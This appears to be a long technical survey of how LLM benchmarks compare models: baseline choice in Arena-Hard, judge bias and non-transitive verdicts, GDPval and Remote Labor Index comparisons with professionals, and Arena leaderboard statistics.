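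The first version used GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which Arena describes as a "strong baseline model". The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, so testing one model takes 1,000 judgments. Li and colleagues then fit Bradley-Terry scores, convert them to win rates against the baseline, and resample the judgments to get confidence intervals.

They also proposed separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, as a measure of how well a benchmark distinguishes models. Of the 190 possible pairs among 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 166 (87.4%). AlpacaEval 2.0 separated 83.2%, and MT-Bench, an older benchmark of 80 two-turn tasks, separated 43 (22.6%).

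Hard prompts contribute to this. Li and colleagues applied the same selection process to another collection of real conversations and obtained 250 prompts that separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 random prompts. The gap between strong and weak models was also wider on prompts with more of the seven qualities. For example, GPT-4's win rate over Llama-2-70B-Chat rose with the prompt's score. A wider gap helps distinguish models of similar strength, but it makes a much stronger model's win rate saturate sooner.

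Separability depends on which models are in the pool. The 20 models in this test ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna-33B, and a pool of models closer in ability would produce more overlapping confidence intervals on the same prompts.

A benchmark can separate two models with high confidence but in the wrong order, so Li and colleagues also measured agreement with Chatbot Arena. A pair of models scores +1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena separate it in the same order, −1 if in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate it. When Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, separability fell only from 87.4% to 81.6%, but agreement fell from 90.9% to 65.6%.

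By late 2024 the strongest models were well ahead of GPT-4-0314. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* database covers 72 models and lists OpenAI's o1-mini highest, at 0.79. The score averages graded verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1. A narrow win apparently counts as 0.75, so o1-mini's average result was slightly better than a narrow win.

### Arena-Hard version 2.0

Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts, mostly about coding and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. The baseline is OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. A strong reasoning model may be only average at creative writing, so two baselines can match the tested models more closely than one.

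*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scores of 28 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and an adjustment for style. OpenAI's o3 leads both sets, with 86.8% on the hard prompts and 92.4% on creative writing. OpenThinker2-32B is last in both, with 4.0% and 4.2%. More recently, LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* page ranked Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash first among 16 models, at 86.2%. The top scores are high but still leave some room for higher ones. However, o3-mini dates from January 2025, and models much stronger than o3 would leave little room.

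On the hard prompts, seven models in the middle of the ranking, including o3-mini, score between 47.9% and 51.3%, and the confidence intervals of all seven overlap. The benchmark therefore does not separate any of the 21 pairs among them.

Rankings in this region can change when an evaluator repeats the same test. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times with identical instructions. The judge ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. GPT-4.1 mini's score ranged only from 52.8 to 54.0, but it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

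Individual verdicts were much less stable than the score. On average, the verdict changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2% of prompts from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it, so most of the changes cancelled out. An evaluator checking those prompts for a regression would have found about 50 apparent declines, although neither model's answers had changed.

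Verdicts changed most often where the judge had little preference. Rerunning the test changed the verdict on 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. A well-matched baseline produces more close calls than a weak one, so individual verdicts against it will be less repeatable. It can still give a better estimate of relative strength, because using many prompts averages out random reversals but does not restore the sensitivity lost when a win rate saturates.

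The choice of judge affects the ranking too. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and the style adjustment, OpenAI models take the first six places on the hard prompts. Gemini 2.5 follows at 55.9%, less than five points above GPT-4.1 mini. In Chatbot Arena, where humans vote, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 1st and GPT-4.1 mini 34th on September 10, 2025. *RLBFF* (2025) attributes the discrepancy to GPT-4.1 favoring OpenAI models, and instead uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's official judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro could similarly favor Google's models.

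### Twenty-two baselines on the same prompts

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard changed their prompts or judges along with their baselines, so comparing their versions cannot isolate the effect of the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues isolated it by using each of 22 models as the baseline in turn and keeping everything else the same. Five open-weight judges (DeepSeek-V3, two versions of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3) compared every pair of models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard version 2.0, making 866,250 judgments in total.

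For each baseline, Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked the models by win rate and compared the result with two reference rankings, one from Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all pairs under the same judge and one from human votes in Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

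These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Baseline | Match with the all-pairs ranking (tau) | Match with the human ranking (tau) | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.913 | 0.495 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

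The 22 models form 231 pairs. Relative to the all-pairs ranking, the benchmark reversed the order of 5 pairs with Gemma 3 27B as the baseline and 21 with o3. The ranking is best when the baseline is of middling strength and gets worse as the baseline becomes weaker or stronger.

The evidence is strongest at the upper end, where o3, the strongest model, was the worst baseline for all five judges, whether the reference was the all-pairs ranking or the human one. Results at the lower end are less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor baseline with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but an above-average one with either version of GPT-OSS. The judges also rated the models' strength differently, so the weakest model may not be the same for each judge.

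The pattern appeared again on AlpacaEval's prompts, where DeepSeek-V3 judged 11 models. Using Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the baseline reversed the order of 1 of the 55 model pairs, while using the very weak Falcon 40B reversed 11. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently the same model that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as its baseline, reversed 6 and was the second-worst baseline.

### Informative comparisons

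Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain the inverted U by counting informative comparisons, those in which two models get different verdicts against the same baseline. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share for any baseline. Differences in this share accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well the baselines reproduced the all-pairs ranking.

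Even an ideal baseline leaves many comparisons uninformative. If every verdict is a plain win or loss, the tested models split on each prompt into those that beat the baseline and those that lose to it, and only pairs with one model from each group are informative. Even when the groups are the same size, which maximizes the number of such pairs, only about half of all pairs are informative. The observed shares of informative pairs can exceed one half because the judges used five levels of verdict.

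A high share does not guarantee a good evaluation. A judge that chose among five verdicts at random would make 80% of comparisons informative by this definition, although its verdicts would provide no evidence. The measure is useful for comparing baselines under one judge, but it can mislead when used to choose between judges.

The share of informative comparisons determines how many prompts an evaluator needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated this number for a sign test, which discards the uninformative comparisons and checks whether one model wins significantly more than half of the rest. The table shows how many prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

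| Better model's share of informative comparisons | Informative comparisons needed | Prompts needed with o3-mini as baseline | Prompts needed with o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few to detect a 55% share with any of the 22 baselines. By the same formula, they are enough to detect a share of about 56% with o3-mini as the baseline and about 57% with o3. A test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts, but still more than 750 for the smallest difference.

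These figures may be optimistic for similar models. The calculation applies the average share of informative comparisons to every pair, but two versions of one model will probably get the same verdict more often than two unrelated models. An evaluator checking for a regression would then need more prompts than the table shows.

Adding prompts brings the rankings from most baselines closer to the human ranking. In tests with 50 to 750 prompts, single-baseline rankings matched the human ranking, on average, about as well as the all-pairs ranking did at around 600 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, the match was still far lower at 750. Adding baselines also helps, but the choice of the first one can matter more. The ranking from a single baseline chosen at random matched the all-pairs ranking with an average tau of about 0.92, compared with 0.82 for o3.

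### The baseline compared with the judge

Evaluators usually put more thought into choosing a judge than a baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much each choice changed agreement with human rankings (tau). When each judge compared all pairs, tau ranged from 0.333 for Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B, a difference of 0.181. With the judge fixed, tau differed by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst baselines.

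The choice of baseline and the choice of judge seem to matter about equally, at least for this set of judges, none of which was a commercial model. The standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.07 across baselines, depending on the judge, and between 0.06 and 0.07 across judges. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison than ranges here because the study tried 22 baselines and only five judges, and a larger set tends to have a wider range.

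The all-pairs ranking is also an imperfect standard, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking had a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking, so the two put about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. Some single baselines matched the human ranking more closely. Qwen3 235B had the second-best match, with a tau of 0.571, although it reproduced the all-pairs ranking worse than most baselines did, with a tau of 0.844. A baseline chosen to reproduce a judge's full set of comparisons will also reproduce that judge's biases.

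Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an external baseline when the evaluation doesn't need one. Someone testing a new training method can compare it directly with the method it would replace. With three models, comparing all pairs takes three judgments per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside baseline. For larger leaderboards, they recommend choosing a baseline of medium strength, testing it on a small sample first, and publishing the share of its comparisons that are informative.

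In a small test with only 10 prompts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated the share of informative comparisons for all 22 possible baselines. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the full results, even with only three tested models. They also always put the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative baselines.

Whether a baseline is middling depends on the models being tested. Among the 22 models in the study, o3-mini was the most informative baseline, so Arena-Hard's choice of it for hard prompts suited that group well. In a group of only newer, stronger models, o3-mini would rank near the bottom. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore say that evaluators must keep recalibrating the baseline to the models they are ranking.

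### Non-transitive verdicts

Ranking models against a fixed baseline also assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive. Suppose a judge prefers A's answer to B's because it is more accurate, B's to C's because it is clearer, and C's to A's because it is more complete. If B is the baseline, A wins and C loses, so the benchmark ranks A above C even though the judge prefers C in a direct comparison. With A as the baseline the order is C, A, B, and with C as the baseline it is B, C, A. No order agrees with all three preferences, and a benchmark that uses only one of these models as its baseline will not reveal the conflict.

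Xu and colleagues tested how often this happens on AlpacaEval's prompts. They selected four sets of three models, with different gaps in strength, and had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judge every pair. They showed each judge the answers twice in each order and averaged the results.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was between 20.9% and 22.9% for all four sets. That is not much more consistent than chance, since a judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time (two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles).

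Position bias caused some of the cycles. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons when the answers swapped places. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging both orders instead of choosing one at random reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44%. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced cycles on prompts where the order of the answers made no difference, which suggests that it applied different criteria to different pairs.

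Changing the instructions helped little. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more non-transitive verdicts. Allowing ties also led to more non-transitive verdicts.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested judges on texts that teachers had compared for how easily students could understand them, and found that the larger model in each family generally produced fewer non-transitive verdicts. Consistency was a weak guide to accuracy, however. Gemma-3-4B was far less transitive than GPT-5.4-nano, but its ranking was not significantly further from the teachers'. Some non-transitive verdicts may even be reasonable, because a judge might find A about equal to B and B about equal to C, yet notice the larger difference between A and C.

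The cycles largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts. Among 20 models, they found no case in which A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were even with each other, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

Small inconsistencies are enough to reorder closely matched models. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of models kept their rank between two lists. This measure is strict because two neighbors that trade places both count as having moved, and sampling error can also cause such swaps. These results are compatible with the high tau values in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, where a typical baseline reversed about 11 of 231 pairs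 of models.

When Xu and colleagues compared all pairs of models instead of comparing each model with a fixed baseline, AlpacaEval's ranking moved modestly closer to Chatbot Arena's. With the adjustment for answer length, Kendall's tau between the two rankings rose from 0.821 to 0.863, which means that 13 of the 190 pairs were reversed instead of 17.

A saturated baseline hides this kind of inconsistency. Each model in a cycle beats one model and loses to another, so a baseline that loses to everything cannot be part of one. Checking for cycles that included text-davinci-003 would have revealed few among the strongest models, because they nearly always beat it. It would not have revealed that Xwin-LM-7B, which scored lower than ChatGPT against that baseline, beat ChatGPT in three quarters of their direct comparisons.

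## Human answers as the comparator

A win rate against a professional's work is easier to interpret than one against a language model, because it means something even to a reader who does not know how good the other models are. Evaluators can also use the price and completion time of the human work to estimate whether a model would save money or time.

However, the human answers stay the same while models improve. A weak model's win rate saturates near 0% because it loses nearly every comparison, and a strong model's may saturate near 100%, as it would against an outdated model baseline.

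### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares models with professionals on ordinary office work. It covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. The main results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

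A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. In one example on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, an audio technician must produce a one-page plan of a touring band's stage that shows the position of every microphone, amplifier and monitor and includes a numbered list of inputs and outputs. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

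Graders work in the same occupation as the task's author. They read the request and the reference files, then rank two or more unlabeled deliverables, which takes over an hour per comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times and gave each attempt to three graders, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

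GDPval's headline figure is the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties, so a tie counts as a full win rather than half of one. If two equally skilled workers tied 20% of the time, each would have a rate of 60%. A rate slightly above 50% therefore does not show that a model is as good as the professionals.

The best model in the first release, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists much higher rates for models from 2026:

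| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI's announcement of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, did not include a GDPval score, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

### Differences between models at 85%

GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.9 percentage points. If OpenAI graded both models as in the original study, and if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the standard error of this lead would be about 1.2 points, so the lead would not be significant. But the nine comparisons on each task are not independent. In the worst case, they provide no more information than a single comparison, and the standard error is 3.5 points. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is significant in either case, while its 4.6-point lead over Claude Opus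 4.7 is significant only if all the comparisons are independent. Both models attempt the same tasks, which should reduce the uncertainty somewhat.

Presentation can also produce differences of this size. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate 5 points by prompting it to check its files for formatting errors and avoid unnecessary text. Before this change, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.

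Disagreement among graders probably keeps the highest achievable win rate below 100%. Two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each grader independently picked the wrong winner in a constant share of comparisons, that share would be about 18%, and even a perfect model would win only about 82% of the time. GPT-5.5's win rate is higher than that, so the assumption cannot be exactly right. Ties count in the model's favor, which may explain the excess, and graders may agree more often when one deliverable is clearly better. Even so, the leading models may be closer to the highest achievable rate than their scores suggest.

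The rate also doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in about 23% of ratings the expert preferred the model's work. Roughly 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as an incorrect diagnosis. A newer model could win many of the comparisons that GPT-5 narrowly lost and still make catastrophic mistakes just as often.

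### GDPval-AA

Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as having no "upper limit" because evaluators could replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. Scores would then have room to rise again, but they would no longer compare models with professionals.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has already made a similar change. Its version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, uses the same 220 tasks but compares models with one another. In version 2.1, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works in an isolated computing environment where it can run code and create files, with up to 250 turns per task. One of three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two models' files, labeled A and B. Artificial Analysis first matches each model with a wide range of opponents, then favors those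 with similar ratings because these comparisons are more informative. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win.

In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking with 1866 Elo points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 26 points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain. But the ranking separates Claude Opus 5.5 from Claude Opus 5, which was 15th with 1730. This 136-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 69%.

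Comparing models directly can also give a very different estimate of the gap between them. In an earlier version of GDPval-AA, GPT-5.5 scored 1769 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1314, according to a table from Anthropic that CodingFleet reproduces. With a 455-point lead, GPT-5.5 should win 93% of their comparisons. If their rates against professionals are treated as ordinary win rates, the implied lead is only 175 points, and GPT-5.5 should win 73%.

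Inconsistent human grading may explain part of this discrepancy, because random errors pull win rates toward 50%. The models also had different tools in the two evaluations, and model judges may reward features that professionals care less about. The larger gap is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

A GDPval-AA score no longer shows how a model compares with a professional. The previous version anchored the scale to human professional work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Version 2.1 instead sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, so Claude Opus 5.5's score means that it should beat that model about 82% of the time. An evaluator can compare models with both professionals and each other by entering the human work as one more competitor. However, if the newest models nearly always beat the human work, the score gap between them will depend largely on comparisons that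 involve older models.

### The Remote Labor Index

On harder work, the same kind of comparison saturated at the bottom. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects, which include architecture, game development and video production, took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633.

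An AI agent receives the original brief and input files. Three evaluators then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of projects an agent completes to this standard its automation rate.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed about six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about two. With so few successes, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 1% to 5% for Manus and from about 0.2% to 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automation rates are therefore of little use for ranking the agents.

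The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues audited every accepted deliverable to guard against false successes.

To rank agents that almost always failed, Mazeika and colleagues also compared the agents' deliverables with each other. Evaluators saw work from two agents, with the professional's version as a reference, and judged which deliverable was closer to satisfying the brief and which had higher overall quality. The judgment about the brief decided the comparison unless both agents had completed the project, in which case quality decided it. Mazeika and colleagues computed Elo scores from these comparisons and set the human score at 1,000.

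| Agent | Automation rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 |

The Elo scores use evidence from projects that both agents failed. For example, if a brief asks for an eight-minute video, an eight-second video and a nearly complete one both fail, but evaluators can still say which is closer to the brief. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means it should win about 64% of comparisons between the two. ChatGPT agent ranks third by Elo score, although it completed fewer projects than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.

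These verdicts are harder to make than a decision to accept or reject. Evaluators gave the same answer (one agent, the other or a tie) in 56.9% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. Evaluators rarely preferred opposite agents, and most disagreements were between a preference and a tie.

The size of the gap between the agents and the professionals is still uncertain. Manus's Elo score is 491 points below the human score, which implies it should match or beat the professional on about 5.6% of projects. Its actual rate was 2.5%, which by itself implies a gap of 636 points. Comparisons between agents give many informative verdicts on their relative strength, but the agents' few successes against human work are the only direct evidence of how far they are behind the professionals.

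A higher Elo score may also have little practical value at this level. A client who needs a finished product would reject two failed deliverables even if one were better than the other.

### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

Newer agents soon scored higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The previous record was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at its high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

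The last column of this table converts each rate to a distance from the professionals, treating the automation rate as a Bradley-Terry win rate:

| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects | Elo points below the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 636 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 545 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 417 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 290 |
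| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 228 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 61 |

The steps from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 and from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 are almost equal in Elo points, but the first added about 10 completed projects and the second about 18. Steady progress looks slow near the bottom of the scale and then appears to accelerate. Some of the increase also comes from scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and files, which the Center for AI Safety improved for its newer tests.

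The index now distinguishes strong models much better than it did at first. With 240 projects, the standard error of an agent's estimated distance from the professionals is about 72 Elo points at a rate of 2.5% and 23 at 41.3%. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is far larger than sampling error can explain. On GDPval-AA, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 36 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, and their confidence intervals overlap. The two benchmarks contain different work, so the gap between two models can be small on one and large on the other.

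### HealthBench and the limits of expert answers

When models outperform the human reference, an evaluator could try to improve the reference by hiring better experts or letting them use AI. An experiment in OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, suggests this may stop working. Physicians wrote replies to some of the conversations. Some worked unaided, while others could start from replies by OpenAI's models and improve them.

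Unaided physicians scored lower than the models. Physicians who started from the replies of September 2024 models improved on them on average, but those who started from the replies of April 2025 models did not. The physicians' edited replies would therefore have been a stronger comparator than the older models' replies, but not stronger than the newer models' replies.

The experiment shows that experts may be unable to raise the reference answer's score on the benchmark, even when they can still recognize a bad answer. It does not show that the models were better doctors. Physicians rarely write long chat replies as part of their work, and HealthBench scores each reply against a list of criteria, which a longer reply has more chances to satisfy. Artificial Analysis now adjusts HealthBench scores for length.

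### Passing a human level

One could reply that evaluators were looking for a high rate against professionals, so saturation is a sign of success. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as EconoTimes notes. A test of that definition needs a human comparator, but it doesn't need much precision once models are well past the threshold. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its GDPval comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties.

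The rate against professionals also has practical uses that an Elo score among models does not. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much faster a professional would work by asking a model for a draft, reviewing it and redoing the task if the draft was worse than human work:

speedup = H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

Here H is the time a professional needs for the task (404 minutes on average), R is the time to review a draft (109 minutes), M is the model's working time and w is its win rate. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, gave a speedup of 0.87, so using it would have wasted time. GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, gave a speedup of 1.12.

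If a newer model takes as long as GPT-5 did, raising its win rate from 85% to 100% increases the speedup from 2.3 to 3.6. Improvements near the top of the scale can therefore matter a great deal to an employer, even though the win rate has become a poor way to tell which of two models is stronger. The formula leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

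A result above the human level applies only to the kind of work in the test. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval but completed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are shorter than those projects and come with precise instructions. GPT-5 performed worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data. The Remote Labor Index also contains far more design, audio and video work, and its evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work.

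An average win rate can also hide types of work in which models still trail professionals. In the first GDPval results, win rates varied widely among occupations and were highest for tasks that took professionals less than two hours. A high overall rate may therefore combine occupations where the comparison is saturated with others where it still separates models well. The public subset has only five tasks per occupation, so an evaluator would need more tasks to tell these occupations apart reliably.

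## Arena leaderboards and the crowding of leading models

Arena, formerly called LMArena, replaces the fixed comparator with a pool of opponents that changes as developers release new models and Arena retires old ones. A leading model therefore always has opponents of similar strength, and its win rate does not saturate. But the leading models are now so close in strength that voters are nearly indifferent between them.

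### From votes to scores

Arena shows visitors the names of the two models only after they vote. According to Arena, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names, and votes between models that the visitor chose by name never count.

Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes at once. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public version of its code, can also take account of the circumstances of each comparison. The extended formula is

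log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x describes something other than the models' strength, such as how much longer A's answer is than B's. The fit estimates each coefficient β together with the scores. If voters tend to prefer longer answers regardless of content, the length coefficient captures that preference, so it doesn't raise a wordy model's score. Arena calls this style control and applies it to its main text ranking.

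New and leading models appear in more battles than others, so Arena reweights the votes to keep this uneven schedule from biasing the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the schedule would affect only the precision of the scores. In practice, a model may do unusually well against certain opponents, and without reweighting, frequent battles against them would raise its score.

Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. When matchups are nearly even, 1,000 votes give a 95% confidence interval of about 22 rating points either way.

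### Why old opponents do not saturate the scores

In mid-November 2026, a table from Arena listed the top text model at 1526 points and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1288. This 238-point gap predicts that the top model would win about 80% of the time. A vote between the two would therefore carry about 65% as much Fisher information as a vote between equals, even though this version of GPT-4 is more than three years old. The two models have probably never been compared directly, so the prediction depends on chains of results through models of intermediate strength.

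On AlpacaEval, by contrast, GPT-4 won 95% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, a model only a few months older. Arena's pool keeps opponents close in strength, but its votes also produce smaller gaps between models of very different ages. Ties, easy prompts and inconsistent voters could all help narrow these gaps.

### Near-indifference at the top

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 text models using 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, and the models in places 7 to 10 were within two points of one another. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives the confidence intervals, though some of its scores differ by a point from those on Arena's page.

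| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Predicted win rate for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 53% |
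| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 54% |
| 29 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 ± 8 | 6,658 | 56% |

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gap between first and 29th place is probably between 32 and 58 points, or a win rate of 55% to 58%. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon is not significant, because the margin of error for the difference is about 11 points.

Arena also shows this uncertainty as a rank spread. A model's best rank is calculated by placing it behind only the rivals whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, and its worst by placing it behind every rival whose interval is not entirely below. A week earlier, the model in first place had a spread of 1 to 3, but the one in 27th had a spread of 16 to 45 despite its 63,082 votes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, then 24th with 3,995 votes, could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th. Over the following week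 it lost 3 points and fell five places.

Collecting more votes is a slow way to separate closely rated models. Two models that are 2 points apart would need roughly 470,000 votes each for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Claude Opus 4.6 has the most votes in the top ten, with 84,188.

Leading models were already crowded together in October 2025, and the spread has varied since. The top eight on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* were within 14 points of each other that month and within 25 points in November 2026. IT之家 reported that the top ten spanned only 15 points in early September 2026. By late November the top ten spanned 26 points, because Google's Gemini 4 models had entered above the previous leaders.

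A strong new model can therefore still take the lead, but only by a small margin. The leader in mid-November was 81 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led in October 2025, so it should win about 61% of their comparisons. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose far more.

### How few votes decide first place

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much a model's rank depends on a few votes. If a model has n votes in near-even matches, removing one win over an equally strong opponent lowers its score by about 347/n Elo points, or about 0.08 points for Gemini 4 Carbon. Removing 86 such wins would erase its lead, though they make up 2% of its votes and fewer than one in 100,000 of all votes in the ranking. Changing 43 wins to losses would have the same effect.

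This is a worst case, because it removes only wins. Removing 86 of the model's votes at random would typically change its score by less than a point. But a small organized group could have a similar effect to the worst case if its members could recognize a model from its answers. Arena tries to prevent this by filtering out votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns and votes in which an answer reveals the model's identity.

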